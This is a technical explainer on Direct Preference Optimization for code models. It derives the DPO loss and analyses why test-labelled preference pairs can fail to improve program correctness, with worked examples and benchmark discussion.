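# Direct Preference Optimization for Code: The Objective and Its Failures Where Correctness Can Be Tested

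## How code models are trained and how their programs are checked

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to imitate human judgements and then use it to train the language model. The paper's experiments covered sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. Several studies have since found that DPO adds little to a code model, or even lowers the share of correct programs, although code seems to suit the method better than those tasks do. A machine can label a pair of programs at almost no cost by running both against tests, with no need for a person to judge which is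 better. The reasons for these results depend on how a model spreads probability over programs and on what passing a test shows about a program.

### A program as a sequence of tokens

A language model writes text in tokens. In code, a token may be a word, part of a variable name, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole program y is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and its logarithm is their sum:

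log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is reinforcement learning's name for the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

The probability that a model assigns to a whole program is tiny. A program of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a log-probability of about −10.3, or roughly one chance in 28,500. If a single token drops from 0.95 to 0.05, the program loses about 95 percent of its probability, even though the other 199 tokens are as likely as before. This matters for code because a single token can determine whether a program works. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that changing one character can completely alter what a program does, so a correct program and a broken one may share nearly all their tokens.

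The program a model rates most probable may not be correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 100 programs per problem from Codex-S, an early OpenAI code model. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5 percent of the problems, while picking one that passed the tests solved 77.5 percent. For many problems, then, the model could write a correct program but did not rate it highest, and much of the training described below is meant to close that gap.

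### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts x with good answers y and adjust the model to minimize the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the example answer lowers the combined probability of all other answers. Chen and colleagues produced Codex-S this way by fine-tuning Codex on correctly implemented standalone functions, which raised its single-attempt score from 28.8 to 37.7 percent. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) gained about 10 percentage points at most model sizes by fine-tuning on only 374 short problems.

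The loss is an imperfect fit for code because it rewards the model for covering every solution in the training set, while a user needs only one program that works. It also uses no examples of wrong programs.

A variant called rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't need human-written solutions. The model writes many programs for each problem, a machine runs the tests, and SFT continues on the programs that passed. This method discards the programs that failed, while preference training uses them too, on the assumption that they also contain information.

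### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the older procedure that Rafailov and colleagues set out to simplify, the pairs first serve to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r(x, y). The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which holds that

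P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the preferences people actually expressed come out as probable as possible. Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing.

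Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write answers that earn a high reward, minus a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model this stage starts from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. With β = 0.1, if an answer is 20 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, from its reward.

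Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason is somewhat weaker when a test suite supplies the reward, since tests run the same way on unfamiliar programs as on familiar ones. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024), which covers tools for running generated code, keeps the penalty alongside a test-based reward, while Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. DPO keeps the reference model and β, but replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss on pairs of answers.

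The usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy samples answers and receives a reward for each. PPO estimates each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected, and raises or lowers the probability of its tokens accordingly. Large updates can make a policy much worse, so *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds a clip. With a clipping constant of 0.2, the objective gives no further gain for raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value at sampling. The clip limits each update relative to the policy that generated the samples, and the KL penalty separately limits total drift from the frozen reference model.

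When tests replace the reward model, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many recent versions also omit PPO's separate network for estimating expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of two such algorithms in the 2026 study, samples a group of programs for each problem. It computes each program's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, and 4 of 16 programs pass, each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

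### On-policy and off-policy data

PPO and GRPO train on programs that the policy has just written, which are called on-policy data. Li and colleagues applied this strictly in their 2026 experiments, using each batch from the current policy for one update before sampling again. Off-policy data comes from people or other models.

Preference pairs can be on-policy or off-policy. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference model and has people label them, but Rafailov and colleagues also expected developers to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. Pairs that a team samples once from its own starting model usually count as on-policy, though they become less so as training changes the policy.

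A rejected program that the policy did not write may contain a mistake the policy would almost never make, and lowering that program's probability then corrects nothing. Fresh samples from the policy show its current mistakes, but they require generating and running new programs throughout training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose *RLTF* method applies reinforcement learning from unit tests, argue that code suits fresh sampling unusually well because running tests takes so little compute.

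### Running the tests

A unit test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. In one problem from Chen and colleagues' collection, the program must add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, a test checks that the program returns 12.

Programs fail in several ways. A compile error, caused by a missing bracket for example, prevents the code from starting. The Python equivalent is a syntax error. A runtime error crashes the program after it starts, perhaps because it reads past the end of a list or runs out of memory. A program can also finish but give the wrong result. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reproduces a message from its testing environment about a program that returned 6 when the correct answer was 22.875. Programs may also exceed a time limit. Because generated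 code can do harm when it runs, Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the host machine and the network.

Some reinforcement-learning work gives these outcomes graded rewards. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error, and the 2024 sandbox paper uses the same scale. Test-labelled preference pairs are usually cruder, because the chosen program passes every test and the rejected program fails at least one, whether it crashed on its first line or mishandled a single rare input.

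Tests also differ in who can see them. Public tests appear as examples in the problem statement, while the judge keeps other tests hidden so that a program cannot pass by listing the published answers. Programming contests use both kinds. The 2022 system AlphaCode generated huge numbers of programs and discarded those that failed the public tests, which removed about 99 percent of them. Thousands still remained for many problems, and only the hidden tests could be used to determine which were correct.

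### Pass@k

The standard score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing exactly k programs and checking them gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-program draws that contain only failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

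Suppose c = 2 of n = 5 programs pass. For k = 1, three of the five possible draws are failures, so pass@1 = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 3, only one of the ten possible draws contains all three failures, so pass@3 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Calculating pass@3 as 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ instead gives 0.784, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

Pass@1 and pass@k for large k can move in opposite directions. A model that concentrates its probability on one approach may do better on a single attempt and worse over many, because its attempts resemble each other. In one of the 2026 reward comparisons, rewarding programs for the fraction of tests they passed, instead of giving a yes-or-no reward, raised pass@1 by 0.3 points and lowered pass@16 by 2.0. Scores also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8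 for pass@100, so two scores are comparable only when the sampling settings match.

### The benchmarks

Five collections of problems recur in the research on DPO for code:

- HumanEval, by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), by Austin and colleagues, has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each, which the prompt shows to the model.
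- APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, assembled from coding websites, has 10,000 problems from beginner to competition level.
- CodeContests, which the AlphaCode team built, has 13,328 training problems from programming competitions, with both correct and incorrect human submissions.
- LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects new contest problems with their release dates, and had grown from 511 problems in May 2024 to 1,055 covering contests up to April 2025.

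The release dates in LiveCodeBench guard against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems. Jain and colleagues found that some models' scores dropped sharply on problems released after a certain month, which suggests that the older problems were in their training data. They also found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. A gain on HumanEval alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a training method works.

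### What "verifiable" means

Correctness is verifiable when a machine can run a program against a set of tests and report whether it passes, without human judgment. A problem can still have many correct programs. CodeContests holds hundreds of human solutions for a typical problem, and they differ in algorithm as well as wording. The chosen program in a preference pair is therefore one of many correct programs. Its probability can fall during training without harm if the lost probability goes to other correct programs, but the fall is very harmful if it goes to broken ones.

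Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a program is correct. In the problem about summing the odd numbers in even positions, a program that forgets to check for oddness still returns the right answers for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 (12) and for a list of five 3s (9). The error shows only on a list such as 30, 13, 24, 321, for which the program returns 54 instead of 0. A suite with only the first two tests would label this program correct.

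Estimates of how often wrong programs pass their tests depend on the method of counting. The AlphaCode team took 50 problems per dataset that its model had apparently solved and inspected one solution to each by hand. About 60 percent of the APPS solutions and 30 percent of the HumanEval solutions were wrong. For CodeContests, generating extra tests and removing poorly tested problems lowered the figure from 62 to 4 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a false-positive rate below 1 percent for APPS problems with two or three tests, but they divided by all such problems, including the great majority that their model failed. Of the 12 two-test problems that the model passed, 8 were false positives. Anyone who wants to train on passing programs needs to know what share of them are wrong, and on that measure the two inspections of APPS agree fairly well.

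Tests can also reject correct programs. If a problem allows several valid outputs, a test that compares a program's output with one stored answer will fail programs that give a different valid output. Jain and colleagues left such problems out of LiveCodeBench for that reason.

Experiments by Li and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the fraction of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it is to correct. Rewarding that fraction gave the model a much denser signal than a yes-or-no reward, but it did not reliably produce better results. On Qwen3-4B, pass@1 was 44.2 percent with the fractional reward and 46.4 percent with the yes-or-no reward. Their explanation is that a brute-force shortcut can pass most tests, while a nearly correct program can fail most of them because of one small bug.

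Efficiency and readability differ from correctness because a faster or clearer program may always exist, whereas a correct program cannot be made more correct. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of DPO on this distinction. It groups correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor design) as goals where a machine can confirm the best outcome, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness as goals where it cannot. Security seems to fit the first group least well, since a program that passes a checker may still have a vulnerability the checker does not cover.

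Contest judges make speed a pass-or-fail test by setting a time limit, but this works only if some test is large enough to make a slow program exceed it. After the AlphaCode team strengthened the tests in CodeContests, 46 percent of the accepted solutions it inspected were still wrong or too slow, and nearly all of those were correct but too slow. Labels from such tests therefore give little information about which program in a pair is faster, and the tests provide no basis for choosing between two programs that both pass.

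## The DPO objective, derived step by step

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by solving the penalized reinforcement-learning objective analytically, then rewriting the solution to eliminate the reward function. The derivation needs little more than logarithms and the fact that probabilities sum to one.

### From a reward to the best policy

For a single prompt x, the objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

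where r can be any reward, whether a learned score or 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit into one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β

Now take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by exp(r(x, y)/β), so that answers with a high reward gain weight. The products no longer sum to one. Dividing by their total repairs this, and that total is the partition function:

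Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The result is a proper probability distribution over answers:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Written in terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model writes a passing program 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. With β = 0.1, each passing program's weight grows by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and π_opt passes 99.6 percent of the time. With β = 1, the factor is only 2.7, and π_opt passes 2.7 percent of the time. In both cases, the relative probabilities of the passing programs stay the same because they all have the same reward. A program with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero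 whatever its reward.

### The cancellation

Knowing the formula for π_opt doesn't make it easy to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^940 sequences of exactly 200 tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum is expensive. They rearrange the formula to solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

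The partition function is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. Writing y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, what remains is

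P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The last step puts the policy under training, π, in the place of the unknown π_opt and adjusts it until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is then the implicit reward of an answer. The margin m is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and the loss for one pair is

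loss = −log σ(m)

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss is the ordinary one for a binary classifier, here used to predict which of two answers is labelled as preferred.

Computing the DPO loss for a pair of programs takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. DPO doesn't require training a reward model or generating text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older procedure keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. Both programs in a pair must answer the same problem, because the partition functions for different problems would not cancel.

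Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping Z(x) discards no information about the reward, at least when the policy can take any distribution. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each such family of rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π / π_ref), provided the reference model gives every answer positive probability.

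### The gradient

The gradient shows what the loss does to the model's parameters. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the reference model's terms vanish because its parameters never change. For one pair this leaves

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Training steps in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the chosen answer's probability and the second lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. It is near 1 when the margin is very negative, 0.5 when the margin is zero, and near 0 when the margin is large and positive. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

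*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's two pushes, toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, into a positive and a negative loss. The positive loss is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, with a weight on each example. The negative loss reverses this for the rejected answers. Both answers in a pair get the same weight, so the two pushes weaken together.

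The loss treats a whole answer as a single action, whereas standard reinforcement learning from human feedback works token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and Park (2024), in *From r to Q*, note this mismatch and show that a token-level derivation also leads to DPO. Xiao and colleagues write that when a long chain of reasoning contains a single mistake, DPO penalizes the entire output. This slightly overstates the effect for two programs with the same opening, because their shared first tokens have identical probabilities in identical contexts, so those terms cancel in the margin and contribute nothing to the gradient. From the first difference onward, every token in the rejected program gets the same downward weight, including tokens that have nothing to do with the bug.

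### A worked example

This example uses one pair of programs and β = 0.1. The table gives each program's log-probability under the reference model and under the policy after some training.

| | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen program | −40 | −39 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Rejected program | −41 | −43 | −2 | −0.2 |

Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero. The loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts from these values, regardless of how the model ranks its two programs. After training, the margin is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3, the loss has fallen to 0.554 and the weight to 0.426.

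The chosen program is now 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rejected program is 86 percent less likely. The weight has barely changed, though, so the pair will continue to influence the model's updates almost as strongly as at the start.

Now suppose the reference model had given the chosen program a log-probability of −45 instead of −40, and training had raised it to −44. The changes, margin, loss and weight would all be the same, but the policy would still rate the rejected program 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. More generally, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin means only that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has moved in the preferred direction since the reference model. The chosen answer may still be less likely than the rejected one, and both may have lost probability.

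### What β does

In the loss, β converts changes in log-probability into reward. With β = 0.5, the changes in the table would give a margin of 1.5, a loss of 0.201 and a weight of 0.182. The weight falls to 0.05 once the log-probability gap between the two programs has widened by about 29 when β is 0.1, but by only about 6 when β is 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the policy change more before a pair's weight becomes small.

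The loss has no separate penalty term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL constraint enters only through the reference model's probabilities, which the loss evaluates only on answers in the dataset. PPO instead measures drift on answers the current policy generates. Earlier work that Xiao and colleagues review found that weakening the constraint generally improved results up to a point. When the constraint was very weak, models gave a few tokens drastically different probabilities and their output collapsed.

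### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

The derivation shows that DPO and penalized reinforcement learning have the same best policy, but only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data covers the answers that matter, and training reaches the optimum.

A consistent ranking is not enough for preferences to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer program A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time, they must prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If they do so only 73 percent of the time, no reward function fits, even though the majority preferences still rank A first and C last. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the model if and only if their log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of programs (A to B, B to C, C back to A). A larger network can't remove a misfit like this, because it comes from describing preferences by differences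 between scores.

Test results violate the condition in another way. The best-fitting margin for a pair is the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite here because a passing program always beats a failing one. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing has a finite target, since the margin between any passing and any failing program is exactly 1 in its best policy. When DPO reaches that margin on the same labels, its loss is still 0.313, and it keeps increasing the margin. No value of β changes this, and in practice how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Human labels are less extreme because people disagree, so similar pairs push the margin in opposite directions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes overfitting to deterministic preferences as a known tendency of DPO and presents Identity Preference Optimization,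 which aims for a fixed margin, as a response.

The coverage condition arises because a fixed dataset constrains only the answers in it. Each pair contains just two of the many possible programs, and the probabilities of the rest depend on how the network generalizes. Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the policy, so it gets feedback on new answers as soon as they become likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) compares the two approaches and finds that generalization can also help, since DPO can sometimes extrapolate to the correct answer when the data contain only mediocre ones.

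Training can reach the optimum only if the network can represent it. According to Wills and colleagues, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that a limited class of policies may be unable to express the reward behind the preferences, even when those preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small example in which DPO learns nothing and returns the reference model, while reinforcement learning with a richer reward model improves on it, and another in which DPO ends up with the better policy. Limited capacity alone therefore doesn't determine which method produces the better policy.

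In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning share an objective only under a further condition, that the best policy favours the chosen answer in every pair in the data. In the best policy, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers equals the reference model's gap plus the difference in reward divided by β, so if the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the best policy does too. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1, this takes a preference of more than 22,000 to 1, which is quite possible between two long programs. But the conclusion seems too strong, because the formula describes the reinforcement-learning optimum, and a policy that fits Bradley–Terry preferences perfectly through DPO has the same gap. The wrong ordering is a real problem, but it comes from the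 KL penalty, which both methods share.

### The standard recipe

A developer first runs supervised fine-tuning and freezes a copy of the resulting model as the reference model. The reference model generates several answers per prompt, and people or tests label pairs of them. Training then minimizes the DPO loss over this fixed set of labeled pairs. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) classify DPO as offline reinforcement learning because the policy never explores during training.

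DPO can learn only from preferences, so test results must first be turned into pairs, which discards some of the information in them. A problem whose sampled programs all pass or all fail yields no pair. When a problem does yield pairs, the labels do not record whether passing programs were common or rare in the sample. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can use a verifiable reward directly, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this difference DPO's main downside.

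Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, raised from zero over the first 150 steps. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method spread only after practitioners had found suitable data and "surprisingly low learning rates". Zephyr-β came first, in October 2023, followed by Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B, all trained with DPO or variants of it.

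### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs from each set, and marked the higher-scoring continuation in each pair as chosen. Across 22 training runs, they measured the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL level, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

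The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, using existing human preferences and β = 0.5. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. At temperature 0, the best setting for PPO, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent. Human judges comparing the two methods preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model further on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve it, which suggests that the rejected summaries carried useful information. On news articles, which were not in the training data, DPO beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time and PPO 26 percent.

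For dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on a public collection of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the chosen answers in the test set. It roughly matched the more compute-intensive method of generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weak because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a stand-in.

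None of the three tasks involved code, although the paper's introduction gives the example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes without reproducing them. The sentiment task is the closest to code because its pairs were labelled automatically, always in favour of the review with the higher classifier score. DPO did well on that task, so noiseless labels alone do not make it fail. But a classifier's score can reflect a small improvement in a review, and changing one word often shifts the score only slightly, whereas one wrong token can make a working program fail every test.

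## What the mathematics shows about the loss

The margin is a difference, so the DPO loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of both programs rise or fall by equal amounts. Suppose that in the worked example, with β = 0.1, training moves the log-probability of the chosen program from −40 to −42 and that of the rejected program from −41 to −50. The implicit rewards are then −0.2 and −0.9, and the margin is 0.7. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.403, although the correct program is only 0.135 times as likely as before. In the earlier version of the example, the correct program became 2.7 times as likely, yet the loss fell only to 0.554.

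Many other outcomes give the same loss of 0.403:

| Change in chosen program's log-probability | Change in rejected program's log-probability | Chosen program's probability, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| +7 | 0 | 1,097 times |
| 0 | −7 | unchanged |
| −2 | −9 | 0.135 times |
| −20 | −27 | 2 billionths |

Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the two programs lose goes to other answers. The loss contains no term for those answers.

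### An answer outside the data

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) base a theorem on this gap. They compare two sets of policies: those that PPO can produce using a reward model trained on a preference dataset, and those that minimize the DPO loss on the same dataset. Theorem 4.1 states that the first set is a proper subset of the second, so every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but some minimizers of the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

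The derivation of DPO shows that putting the best policy for a reward model into the DPO loss gives the reward model's own loss, and that both losses have the same minimum. A policy that exploits a mistake in a reward model is therefore also among DPO's solutions.

To show that DPO has additional solutions, Xu and colleagues use an example with three answers and a single preference pair, A over B:

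| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, no matter how much probability the policy gives C. PPO cannot reach the policy in the middle row because PPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. C's reference probability is zero, so it also gives C zero probability.

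The example depends on the reference model giving C zero probability. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every answer positive probability when they prove that DPO can represent any reward. Here, computing C's implicit reward would require dividing by zero. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so apart from rounding, no real reference model gives an answer zero probability.

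Without the zero, the two sets of policies are the same. Any policy π is the best policy for its own implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), and if π minimizes the DPO loss, that reward minimizes the reward model's loss. A reward model trained only on A and B can give C any score, including one that leads PPO to put a probability of 0.9 on C. Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They name the narrow coverage of the preference data as the root cause and note that a learned reward model may also overrate unseen answers.

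The theorem is therefore a weaker comparison of DPO and PPO with a learned reward than it looks. The two methods differ more for code, where tests can replace the reward model and give PPO the true reward for the output C as soon as the policy writes it.

Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts, eight possible answers and a small neural network as the policy. The preference data covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO's explicit KL penalty limited the effect of these errors on the policy. This is better evidence than the three-answer example because the reference model gave the uncovered answer positive probability. However, eight answers are far fewer than the number of possible programs.

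### Whether the unlabelled program works

Yin and colleagues give a version of the counterexample without the zero. Their reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the data again contain one pair, with A preferred to B. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has zero DPO loss even though A has become less likely. SFT on A has zero loss only when A's probability is 1. (Their proof swaps the two reference probabilities at one step, which doesn't affect the result.) They conclude that where a machine can confirm the best answer, SFT is enough and DPO may do harm.

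The harm depends on whether C, which has no label, works. If C is broken, the share of correct programs falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but if it works, the share rises from 0.8 to 1. In practice, C stands for all the programs outside the pair, some of which pass. Suppose passing programs hold a fraction q of C's probability, and q stays constant during training. The correct share then goes from 0.3 + 0.5q to 0.2 + 0.8q, which is an improvement when q is above one third. This policy is therefore better than the reference model on a problem that the reference model usually solves.

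It is also only one of many policies with zero loss. Another removes B and keeps A and C in their original proportion, giving A a probability of 0.375 and C 0.625. That policy increases the correct share whether or not C works. The counterexample proves that a minimizer of the DPO loss can be worse than the reference model. This is a real defect, but the counterexample is not evidence of how often training ends at a bad minimizer.

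The guarantee for SFT assumes zero loss, which is possible only if the training data contain a single distinct program for each problem. If the data contain two correct programs equally often, the best SFT policy gives each probability 0.5, and the loss cannot fall below log 2. This does not lower the pass rate on that problem, since both programs are correct, but it means the zero-loss assumption fails for a collection such as CodeContests, which has hundreds of solutions to a typical problem. A model that does give probability 1 to a training solution has memorized it, which is weak evidence of how the model will perform on problems it has not seen.

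Yin and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for DPO when the goal is something like efficiency, where C might be faster than A. They are right that this case differs from correctness, because moving probability from a passing program to another program might improve speed but can never improve correctness. But no pair in the data compares A with C, so the loss gives no reason to expect C to be faster.

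### Labels that are always certain

As the derivation showed, test labels push the margin toward infinity whatever the value of β. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the ideal DPO policy in terms of p, the true probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer:

π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = (π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

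The last factor is the amount by which training should change the ratio between the two answers:

| p | Factor with β = 1 | Factor with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The choice of β therefore matters a great deal for uncertain preferences and not at all when p is 1.

A pair of equally good answers, as in the top row, should leave the reference model's ratio unchanged, so adding such pairs ought to keep the policy near the reference model. In translation and summarization experiments, the same researchers found that near-tied pairs did have this effect on DPO but worsened task performance. Test-labelled data normally contain no such pairs.

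Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make the argument about certain labels in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, and add that small samples make uncertain preferences look certain. If 80 percent of people prefer A, three judges will all choose A about half the time, and with only one label per pair every preference looks certain. More judges would solve this for human labels, but more labels don't help when the preference comes from tests, because it really is certain.

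Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out which policies minimize the DPO loss. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair, that the model has a separate parameter for each answer, and that every reference probability is positive. Under these assumptions, a policy minimizes the loss if it gives no probability to the rejected answers and some probability, however small, to each chosen one. Such a policy can give nearly all its probability to answers outside the data. In their analysis, β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change which policies minimize the loss.

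Penalized reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward keeps its finite target. If the reference model writes correct programs with probability s, the best policy's correct share is

s · exp(1/β) / (s · exp(1/β) + 1 − s)

If passing programs start with 0.2 of the probability, their share becomes about 0.40 with β = 1 and 0.9998 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the log-probability of every passing program rises by 1.6 and that of every failing program falls by 8.4, so the gap between them widens by 10. The objective determines the size of both the rise and the fall, while the DPO loss leaves open how the change in the gap is divided between them.

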